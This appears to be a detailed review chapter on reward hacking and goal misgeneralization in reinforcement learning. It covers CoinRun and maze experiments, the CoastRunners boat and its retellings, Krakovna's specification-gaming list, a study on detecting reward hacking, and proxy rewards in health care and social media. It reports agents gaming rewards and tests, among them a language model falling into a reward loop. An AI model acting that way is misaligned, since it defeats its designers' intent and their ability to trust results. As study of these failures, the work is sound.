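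Seaquest has a milder version of the same problem. Removing the enemies leaves nothing to shoot for points and makes rescuing swimmers the main way to score, so an agent that had learned to shoot very well would still score almost nothing.

The human study was not a like-for-like comparison either. Everyone played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. They could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, whereas the agents could not. Participants read a page explaining the aim, scoring and controls, and the sample page for Freeway also told them that all the cars would be stopped. The agents' failures are still real, but the gap between people and agents partly reflects instructions and continued learning. The paper's title makes sense only because the paper defines "intelligence" narrowly, as the ability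 to adapt to simplifications like these.

The researchers chose these 15 variations because they expected people not to do worse on them, whereas most agents did. So "10 of 15" doesn't estimate how often agents fail when a game becomes easier. Some of the other variations helped the agents. In StarGunner, for example, freezing the flying enemies raised IMPALA's score from about 167,000 to 878,000.

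The case for a shortcut is strongest in Pong because the researchers identified a particular cue, broke its connection with the ball, and showed that an agent trained without the cue could still play. The same approach would help with the other games. Training new agents from scratch on each simplified version, as Farebrother and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether it is easy for agents as well as people. Testing a Freeway agent after a few minutes of practice with stopped cars would help separate missing experience from a deeper fault, since an agent that only lacked experience should recover quickly.

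## What did randomly generated levels show about the goals agents learn?

Testing an agent on a changed Atari game requires finding or making the changed version, whereas procedural generation supplies millions of new levels. Early tests on such levels showed how much agents memorize. Later tests showed that an agent can handle levels it has never seen and still pursue the wrong goal.

### Separate levels for training and testing

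In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a single coin at the right end without touching obstacles, some of which move. Only the coin earns a reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure overfitting. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The difference between the training and test scores is the *generalization gap*.

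Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents did best when every episode used a new level, for a total of about two million levels. Adding randomness to the agents' actions during training also helped, and it helped more than standard remedies such as penalizing large weights.

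The Procgen suite extended this test to 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also imitated the Atari set-up by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels, with each episode starting at the first level and ending at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then tested them on randomly chosen levels, the scores showed that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution."

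### How to read a generalization gap

A generalization gap is one score minus another, so it doesn't show whether either score is good. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents' scores with those from random play on the same levels. The agents had trained with PPO on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, for 8 million steps.

The trained networks' scores depended on how the software chose actions during the test. A network trained with PPO gives each action a probability. The software can *sample*, picking actions at random according to those probabilities, or act *greedily*, always taking the most probable one. On new levels of Miner, random play scored 1.17. The trained networks scored 5.93 with sampling but only 0.60 with greedy play, and all six did worse than random play when greedy. Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may repeat a failing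 route forever, while random moves would eventually get it out, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. In FruitBot, however, greedy play scored higher than sampling, 25.8 to 22.9.

Keshari also audited the evaluation code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them test agents on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents like these. In nine, the test code does not set this explicitly but inherits it from a default setting or from the training code. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and sampling does measure the policy that training produced. But rerunning one of these tests greedily could produce a very different gap for the same network.

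In CoinRun, the gap between Keshari's agents' scores on training levels and new levels was only 0.02 when the agents sampled their actions. They averaged 5.72 on new levels. A coin is worth 10 points, so they missed it in more than two-fifths of those levels. These agents had trained only briefly and were weaker than usual, but their results show that a small gap can mean equally mediocre play on both sets of levels.

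In CoinRun, similarly high scores on training and test levels don't show whether an agent learned to go after the coin or to run to the end of the level. The generator varies the terrain, obstacles and backgrounds but always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so both strategies score equally well.

### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) told these two kinds of agent apart by moving the coin. They define goal misgeneralization as a capable agent getting low reward in new conditions because it appears to be optimizing a different reward, whereas reward hacking earns a high reward. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post about an earlier version of the work, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) hoped the examples would draw attention to this problem as CoastRunners had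 drawn attention to faulty rewards.

To make "appears to be optimizing" precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when it started from somewhere else. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so in the Procgen games they inferred goals from the agents' behavior.

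In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level and in a random place in every test level. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The second experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

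In the third experiment, the agent trained in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location did not help it find the goal. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which exclude mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

In the fourth experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Collecting spare keys mostly delays the last reward, so it fits the definition's "low reward" poorly.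 Trying to reach the inventory keys fits better because it leaves chests unopened.

### Does the agent want to go right?

The CoinRun result seems to show that the agent learned to go right, but it could also have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

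The same network also estimates future reward, which PPO uses in training but not to choose actions. That estimate was highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The network had therefore learned to choose actions using one substitute for the coin, going right, and to estimate reward using another, being at the wall.

The coin may still have had some effect on the agent's actions. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see the coin and touched it only by accident. The trained agent missed it less often.

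Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, so the agent could have reached most of its coins by accident.

With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it has two possible causes. The agent might be slightly drawn to coins, or it might survive obstacles that stop the baseline and so run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with a coin in view behind it. The invisible-coin comparison is a better test because it controls for the agent's skill at dodging obstacles.

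The maze agent's behaviour was more mixed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them and was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. A simple formula using three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

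Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through it track where the cheese is. By raising one of the 32,768 values at that stage, they could often send the agent to a part of the maze they had chosen. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so other parts of the network must track it too. The agent had learned to go to the cheese as well as to the corner, and the layout of the maze helped determine which it did.

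### Colour, shape and the random seed

The experiment with the gem and the line seems to show that agents generalize by colour rather than shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, and this made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might choose the gem because it could not see the line. After the researchers redrew both objects to stay visible, most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

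When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents preferred the line. The reason is how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. Against a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem. The same agent can see a green line, which also has the shape it trained on.

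An agent's reliance on one grid or the other depended on its random seed, the number that sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. This reliance accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. In a later batch of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so a researcher who trained just a few agents would probably never see one like it.

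Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference: shape generally mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of which it had not trained on. The mazes, objects and networks in this study differed from those of Langosco and colleagues, so neither result supports a general rule about what networks prefer.

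The agents' choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and converted differences between scores into probabilities, using the same formula as a reward model. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often.

An agent's first goal continued to influence it after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and the second goal's new features less. Reversing the order of the training stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few variables that predicted an agent's preferences well from its training history, although only in these simple mazes.

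*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about CoinRun and similar cases, suggested that agents may learn the simplest goal that works in training, because more settings of the network's weights would produce it. One reply suggested looking instead at the order in which an agent learns things. Brown and Young's two-stage experiments support the reply, since an agent's preference between the same two goals could differ depending on which came first.

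### Was there a right answer to learn?

One could object that these agents did nothing wrong. The designers wanted them to pursue the coin, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in the CoinRun training levels, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals. A person who had seen only those levels might also conclude that the aim was to get to the end.

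Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They say the gem experiment was a failure only if the designers wanted lines, and that such failures are unavoidable when an agent's built-in tendencies do not match what its designers intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues likewise describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

But developers face the same ambiguity when they release a system, because they cannot vary everything during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user always met friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever the user prefers. No amount of pre-pandemic data would distinguish the two goals, and few developers would have thought to simulate a pandemic. The CoinRun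 agent did not disregard any evidence, as the objection says, but that does not help someone who has to rely on such an agent.

In other cases, training did give the agent evidence against the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it for 200 steps, long enough that it often destroyed all the monsters. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

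They also found a case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to fail, and they point out that such examples are little evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. The videos of their version of the CoinRun test on the website *Goal Misgeneralization* are labeled "cherry-picked".

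### How much variety is enough?

The simplest remedy is more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. But they knew to vary the coin's position because they had set up the failure themselves. Developers would have to guess which of the many things that stay constant in training will later change.

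Armstrong and colleagues tried a method, ACE, that uses 50 levels with the coin in random places but no information about the reward in those levels. It generates two goals that both fit the original training, and a person then picks the right one. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it works or try it on other games.

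*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how rare the informative levels can be before training fails. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, an agent that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, while a perfect one averages 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce the agent that ignores the cheese. The paper proves more generally that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of informative levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short.

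Standard training failed in this way in their own simple mazes. In a cheese-in-the-corner game and a version of keys and chests, agents learned the wrong goal unless the reward distinguished between the goals in about 10% of the levels. In a third game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. These results also weaken the objection that the agent had no way to know which goal was intended. In the first two games, agents still learned the wrong goal when the reward distinguished between the goals in 5% of the levels.

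Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has most to gain. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best value that any policy could achieve there minus the value of its own policy:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ is the level. *Minimax-regret training* uses a program called an adversary to search for levels where the agent's regret is high, then trains the agent on them. In the cheese example, an agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in 99% of levels and close to 1 in the rest. The adversary would keep choosing from the other 1% until the agent learned to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this training comes within some margin of its optimum, the agent's average reward will be within the same margin of the best possible, whatever mix of those levels it later meets.

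Real adversaries are less thorough. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method the researchers tried worked when 1% of levels were informative, but standard training failed. In keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training. The software estimated the best possible score on a level from the highest score any agent had reached on it. Agents seldom get a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimates were too low and the adversary missed the informative levels. When the researchers computed the best score exactly, their most flexible adversary worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. But an exact best score is rarely available outside small mazes.

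The method also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels the adversary seeks out, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be misspecified in exactly those levels. The method is therefore a remedy only for goal misgeneralization. If regret were measured by the CoastRunners score, a boat that finished the race normally would have high regret and the circling boat almost none, so minimax-regret training would push the agent towards circling in the lagoon.

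## How did a few game examples become the standard picture of reward hacking?

The circling boat comes from a single experiment, which OpenAI described in a short blog post in December 2016. Sixteen months later, Krakovna was already calling it "a classic example", and survey authors were still using it in 2026. Some writers changed details when they retold it, and people who compiled lists of such cases included it with dozens of others chosen for being striking.

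### From an imaginary robot to a boat on video

Six months before the blog post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems concerning AI accidents. Its main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If its designers measure its work by how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with clean offices, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper doesn't include the boat race and mentions video games only in passing.

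"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes a commercial example, a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type brings those advertisements more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can become permanent. Amodei and colleagues expected developers to catch obvious faults of this kind in testing, or after a temporary loss of revenue. They were more concerned about complicated rewards and agents that act over long periods. They also argued that bad objectives have recurring causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes. For example, designers can often measure only part of what they want.

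This argument was mostly about hypothetical failures, and the boat race gave it a real example. Dario Amodei co-wrote both the paper and the blog post, and the post refers readers to the paper. The boat was also a better demonstration than the advertisements, because anyone who knows what a race is can see within seconds what went wrong. The post called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game but presented it as a sign of a general difficulty. One example is weak evidence that the difficulty is general, and that claim rests mainly on the paper's reasoning.

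### The boat race rebuilt on a grid

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the boat race as one of a set of small test environments. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. A separate performance measure, which the agent never sees, counts clockwise minus anticlockwise movement.

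A full lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow squares, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. An agent can also step backwards off an arrow square and forwards onto it again, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, the same rate as a full lap. Over a 100-step episode, both strategies earn about 50 points, but the second makes no progress around the track. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to go back and forth.

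The grid version is therefore a milder case than CoastRunners, where circling earned more reward than finishing. On the grid, the two strategies earn the same reward. The CoinRun training levels are similar in that the agent has no reward-based reason to prefer one strategy over the other.

Leike and colleagues explain the loophole by saying that the reward is not "potential shaped". *Reward shaping* means adding rewards for steps on the way to a goal, so that the agent learns faster. In the potential-based form, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

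$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If γ is 1, the agent loses by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward, so going back and forth earns nothing extra. Rewards of this form also leave the best policy unchanged. The arrow squares break the rule because they give 3 points for entering and take nothing away for backing out. On a circular track, Φ would also have to count the total distance travelled clockwise, because if it depended only on the boat's position, a complete lap would earn nothing extra either.

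Leike and colleagues deliberately judge an agent by a measure it cannot see. One could call this unfair, but their aim is to show what goes wrong when an agent follows a faulty reward to the letter. They add that an agent has a reason to overcome ordinary obstacles, because that earns more reward, but no reason to correct a faulty reward. They also warn that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one.

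Researchers still use the grid. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses it to study networks with only 15,749 parameters. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) presents it to language models as text, and GPT-5-mini fell into the same two-square loop.

### Collecting the stories

Researchers who evolve programs had been telling each other similar stories for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) set out to record them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* before they were lost. They asked for submissions on mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. In one story from 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk, but they grew tall and fell over. The collection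 also includes the blinking platforms in Q\*bert. Only two of its four categories are about faults. The others cover evolved solutions that were better than researchers expected or that resembled something in nature.

In April 2018 Krakovna combined several existing lists into one public spreadsheet with 30 examples, and readers later contributed 20 more through a form. She included only behaviour that was clearly a hack, leaving out strategies that were merely surprising or poor. She estimated that she spent about ten hours on the list, and she was surprised by how widely people used it. She thought it had caught on partly because it was fun to read, and partly because it had a standard format and accepted contributions.

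The list reached the press the same year. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* retold the Tetris and Q\*bert cases, and Boing Boing compared the programs to mischievous genies. "Cheating" and "mischievous genies" both suggest a program that understands a request and twists it, but the Q\*bert agent was given no request and learned only from the screen and the score. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduced the subject to policymakers.

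In the DeepMind essay *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues gave a more careful account than the press had. By then the list had about 60 examples. The essay points out that loopholes don't matter when researchers use Atari games only to test learning algorithms. Finding one may even be a good sign, because it shows the algorithm can find new ways to reach a stated objective. Loopholes become a problem when someone wants the task itself done. The essay also argues that correct rewards become more important as agents improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

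### How retelling changed the boat race

According to OpenAI, the points came from the game's own scoring, but Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track.

On OpenAI's account, the mistake was to adopt a ready-made score without checking what it rewarded. If the points were instead a shaping reward, the mistake would be that a designer had built it badly, and the remedy would be potential-based shaping. But that only helps an agent find what some other reward already favours, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention any reward for finishing.

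The shaping explanation may have come from the grid version, where researchers did design the reward. Four of the essay's nine authors had worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Krakovna's list already contained a better example of faulty shaping. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

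Later accounts changed other details. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent receives points for targets as an incentive to complete laps, much as in the DeepMind essay. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says the agent earned reward for winning the race as well as for collecting items. That makes the failure sound stranger than the one OpenAI reported, because the agent would have been passing up a reward for doing what its designers wanted. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a textbook supplement, describes the scoring correctly but calls CoastRunners an Atari game, although it was a web game.

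*AI Finds A Way* (2026) stays closer to the original and asks whether the agent would still have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. OpenAI's post reports no such test, so it doesn't show how much the result depended on one feature of one course.

The boat experiment also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI, as *Incident 65*. The entry names OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party. An automatic classifier labelled the timing "Post-deployment" and the risk as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. But the agent ran in an internal experiment, and OpenAI reported no harm. Anyone who uses these labels to count post-deployment incidents will include this experiment by mistake.

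### What is on the list?

*Specification Gaming Examples* is a public copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet with 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Sorting them by setting gives these counts:

| Setting | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 11 | Luring an enemy off a platform in Q\*bert |
| Other video games | 11 | Circling for targets in CoastRunners |
| Board and other games | 4 | A Go program that passes forever |
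| Simulated bodies, robots and machines | 22 | A creature bred for speed that falls over |
| Physical hardware | 4 | A robot vacuum that reverses because its bumpers are at the front |
| Other software | 10 | A program-repair tool that deletes the file of correct answers |

Video games and simulated bodies or machines account for 44 of the 62 entries, or 71%. A few entries could go in more than one group, but moving them would not change the overall pattern.

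Only one entry clearly describes a product in public use, the online game Elite Dangerous, where computer-controlled opponents began attacking players with overpowered weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that attributes this to a networking fault, and it doesn't mention any program being trained to increase a reward. The list therefore contains no clear case of reward hacking in a deployed system.

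Of the list's 62 entries, fourteen credit the collection by Lehman and colleagues and three come from Murphy's game-playing program, so they are not all independent discoveries. The screening was also imperfect. The list includes the Road Runner agent that dies on purpose, although Saunders and colleagues considered that behavior a local optimum. Another entry, an Elevator Action agent that stays on the first floor and repeatedly kills the same enemy for "a small amount of reward", sounds more like weak play than a clear hack.

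### What can a list of exploits prove?

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that reward hacking happens. But Krakovna found that people shown only one example tend to say that the designer should just close that loophole. After seeing 50, they find it harder to believe that designers will think of every loophole in advance.

Researchers who tried fixing loopholes one at a time provide the best evidence against doing so. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first measured how high each creature's centre of gravity rose, and some creatures became tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height of whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy top and flipped over, which swung the lowest block into the air.

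Charles Ofria had a similar experience with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

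But these patches often worked in the end. Sims's creatures eventually found realistic ways of moving, and the program-repair tool that had deleted the correct answers later produced working repairs. The researchers could see each failure and easily run the experiment again. These cases show that a first fix may not be enough. Anyone who concludes that fixing loopholes one at a time will fail for more complex systems must also assume that those systems have many more loopholes, or that their failures are harder to see or do more harm.

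A list of examples can't show how often reward hacking happens, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many agents did not exploit their rewards. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that their list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem", but it demonstrates the problem's variety. The list could understate or overstate the problem. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix such faults and move on without publishing them, so many cases never reach a collection. But people who answer a request for stories are likely to send their best ones.

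A list also cannot show where the problem matters most, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that one in ten exploits in video games reaches the list, but only one in a thousand in commercial systems. A list with 22 video-game cases and one commercial case would then represent 220 exploits in games and 1,000 in commercial systems. These rates are invented, but the difference is plausible, since a burning boat going in circles is obvious on video, while Amodei and colleagues warned that hacks inside a larger system can often go undetected. Companies may also have little reason to publicize the hacks they find. The lack of deployed cases on the list is therefore weak evidence that deployed systems are free of the problem.

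### An attempt to count

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to measure directly how often reward hacking occurs. They collected 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated-body tasks, three grid worlds and three environments built to provoke reward hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate for the Atari games was 28.7%.

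The researchers also built six automatic detectors. One compares the training reward with a measure of the true objective, and another flags scores far outside the usual range. According to the experts' labels, 78.4% of flagged episodes were real cases, and the detectors caught 81.7% of all real cases. In 1,000 episodes with 213 real cases, they would find about 174, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. The 222 flags would be close to the number of real cases, but more than a fifth of the flags would be wrong.

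The detectors themselves labeled the other 13,091 episodes, with an episode counted as hacking if at least three of the six flagged it. This gave a rate of 23.7% for the full set. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning is circular and call the result exploratory. The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. One or two detectors flagged a further 18.3% of these episodes, and counting those would raise the rate to about 42%.

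Even the expert-labelled rate is hard to interpret. For Atari, the true objective was based on "game completion metrics", but Asteroids has no final level to complete, and the aim of Pong is to score points. The paper doesn't say what the experts counted as hacking in these games. The detector for unusual scores might wrongly flag the first Breakout agent to send the ball behind the wall, and miss a score loop that most agents had already found.

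Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The study covers 15 environments and five algorithms, with ten runs of each combination, so its 15,247 episodes come to about 20 per run. Yet the researchers report that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800. This is possible if they sampled episodes from much longer runs, but they don't say so. They also refer to all 2,156 expert-labelled episodes as free of hacking when they describe a comparison method, which contradicts their main result. Finally, they write that hacking rates are 31.2% higher with discrete actions than with continuous control. In their results, 31.2% is the Atari rate itself, and the gap between Atari and the simulated bodies is 12.8 percentage points.

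The detectors could help a researcher choose which episodes to watch if the true objective is already measurable, but they are not reliable enough to establish how common reward hacking is. The 21.3% figure comes from what three experts saw in a set of environments, some of which were designed to produce reward hacking, so it can't serve as an estimate for game-playing agents in general.

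## How do rewards in deployed systems differ from game scores?

Rewards in hospitals, social networks and self-driving cars differ from an arcade score in at least six ways, so even a perfect count of reward hacking in games would not give the rate in those settings. Some differences make games look worse than other settings. For example, an agent that can replay a game millions of times has an unusually good chance of finding a loophole. Other differences make games look better, because a badly specified game score harms nobody and people can often see the fault by watching the agent play.

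### The score is cheap and exact

ALE reads the score from the running game, so an agent can make 50 million decisions and get a correct reward after each one with almost no extra work. Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the game programmer John Carmack, could not get the score this way when it built a robot to play on a real console. Carmack's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) describe a camera pointed at the screen, motors that move a joystick, and a laptop running the agent. Reading the score reliably was the trickiest part. The team had several score readers and still worried that they would fail during the public demonstration. It dropped Yar's Revenge, which doesn't show the score most of the time, and Berzerk, which moves it around the screen.

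*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that doesn't need to read digits. A small computer runs ALE and displays the game next to square markers, similar to QR codes, that a camera can easily recognize. One marker shows whether the latest reward is 0, 1 or −1. Another changes whenever a new reward arrives, so the agent can count rewards that come in quick succession. Agents learned six games over about 145 hours of play without human intervention. The markers worked because the emulator already had the exact score and only had to display it clearly.

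Health systems have no exact measure of how much care a patient needs, so they use something they can count. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Care for sicker people generally costs more, and by some measures of accuracy cost looked like an effective proxy for health.

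Unequal access to care means the US spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. At the risk score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

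The algorithm predicted costs, as its developers intended, and even a perfect prediction of costs would have understated Black patients' needs. This harm did not require an agent to explore or find a loophole, so someone who had learned about misspecification only from the circling boat might look for strange behaviour by a powerful optimizer and miss a case like this.

Changing what the algorithm predicted largely corrected the problem. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

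### One designer chose the score

The makers of an Atari game could decide for themselves how many points a shark was worth, but a social network's ranking algorithm affects people who want different things from it. The company wants users to keep coming back, users want posts they will be glad to have seen, and everyone else has an interest in how the network affects public debate.

In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement is almost as easy to count as Atari points. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also reflected what users said they wanted. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most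 recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user whether he or she wanted to see tweets like each of these.

Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, however, users liked the algorithm's choices less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for users' preferences on average, but a poor one for political tweets. The differences in preference were small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

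Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead would not satisfy everyone either. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets that each user rated highest from the roughly 20 collected. The selected tweets were less angry and hostile, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation may not show what a platform could achieve, because there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, but it does show that giving users what they want can differ from making public debate healthier.

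Designing a reward for driving also means balancing many interests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those affected. The reward has to combine progress, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, comfort and other factors into one number. Official measures cover fewer of these factors. California, for example, requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver takes over more often, which prevents collisions but makes this figure worse.

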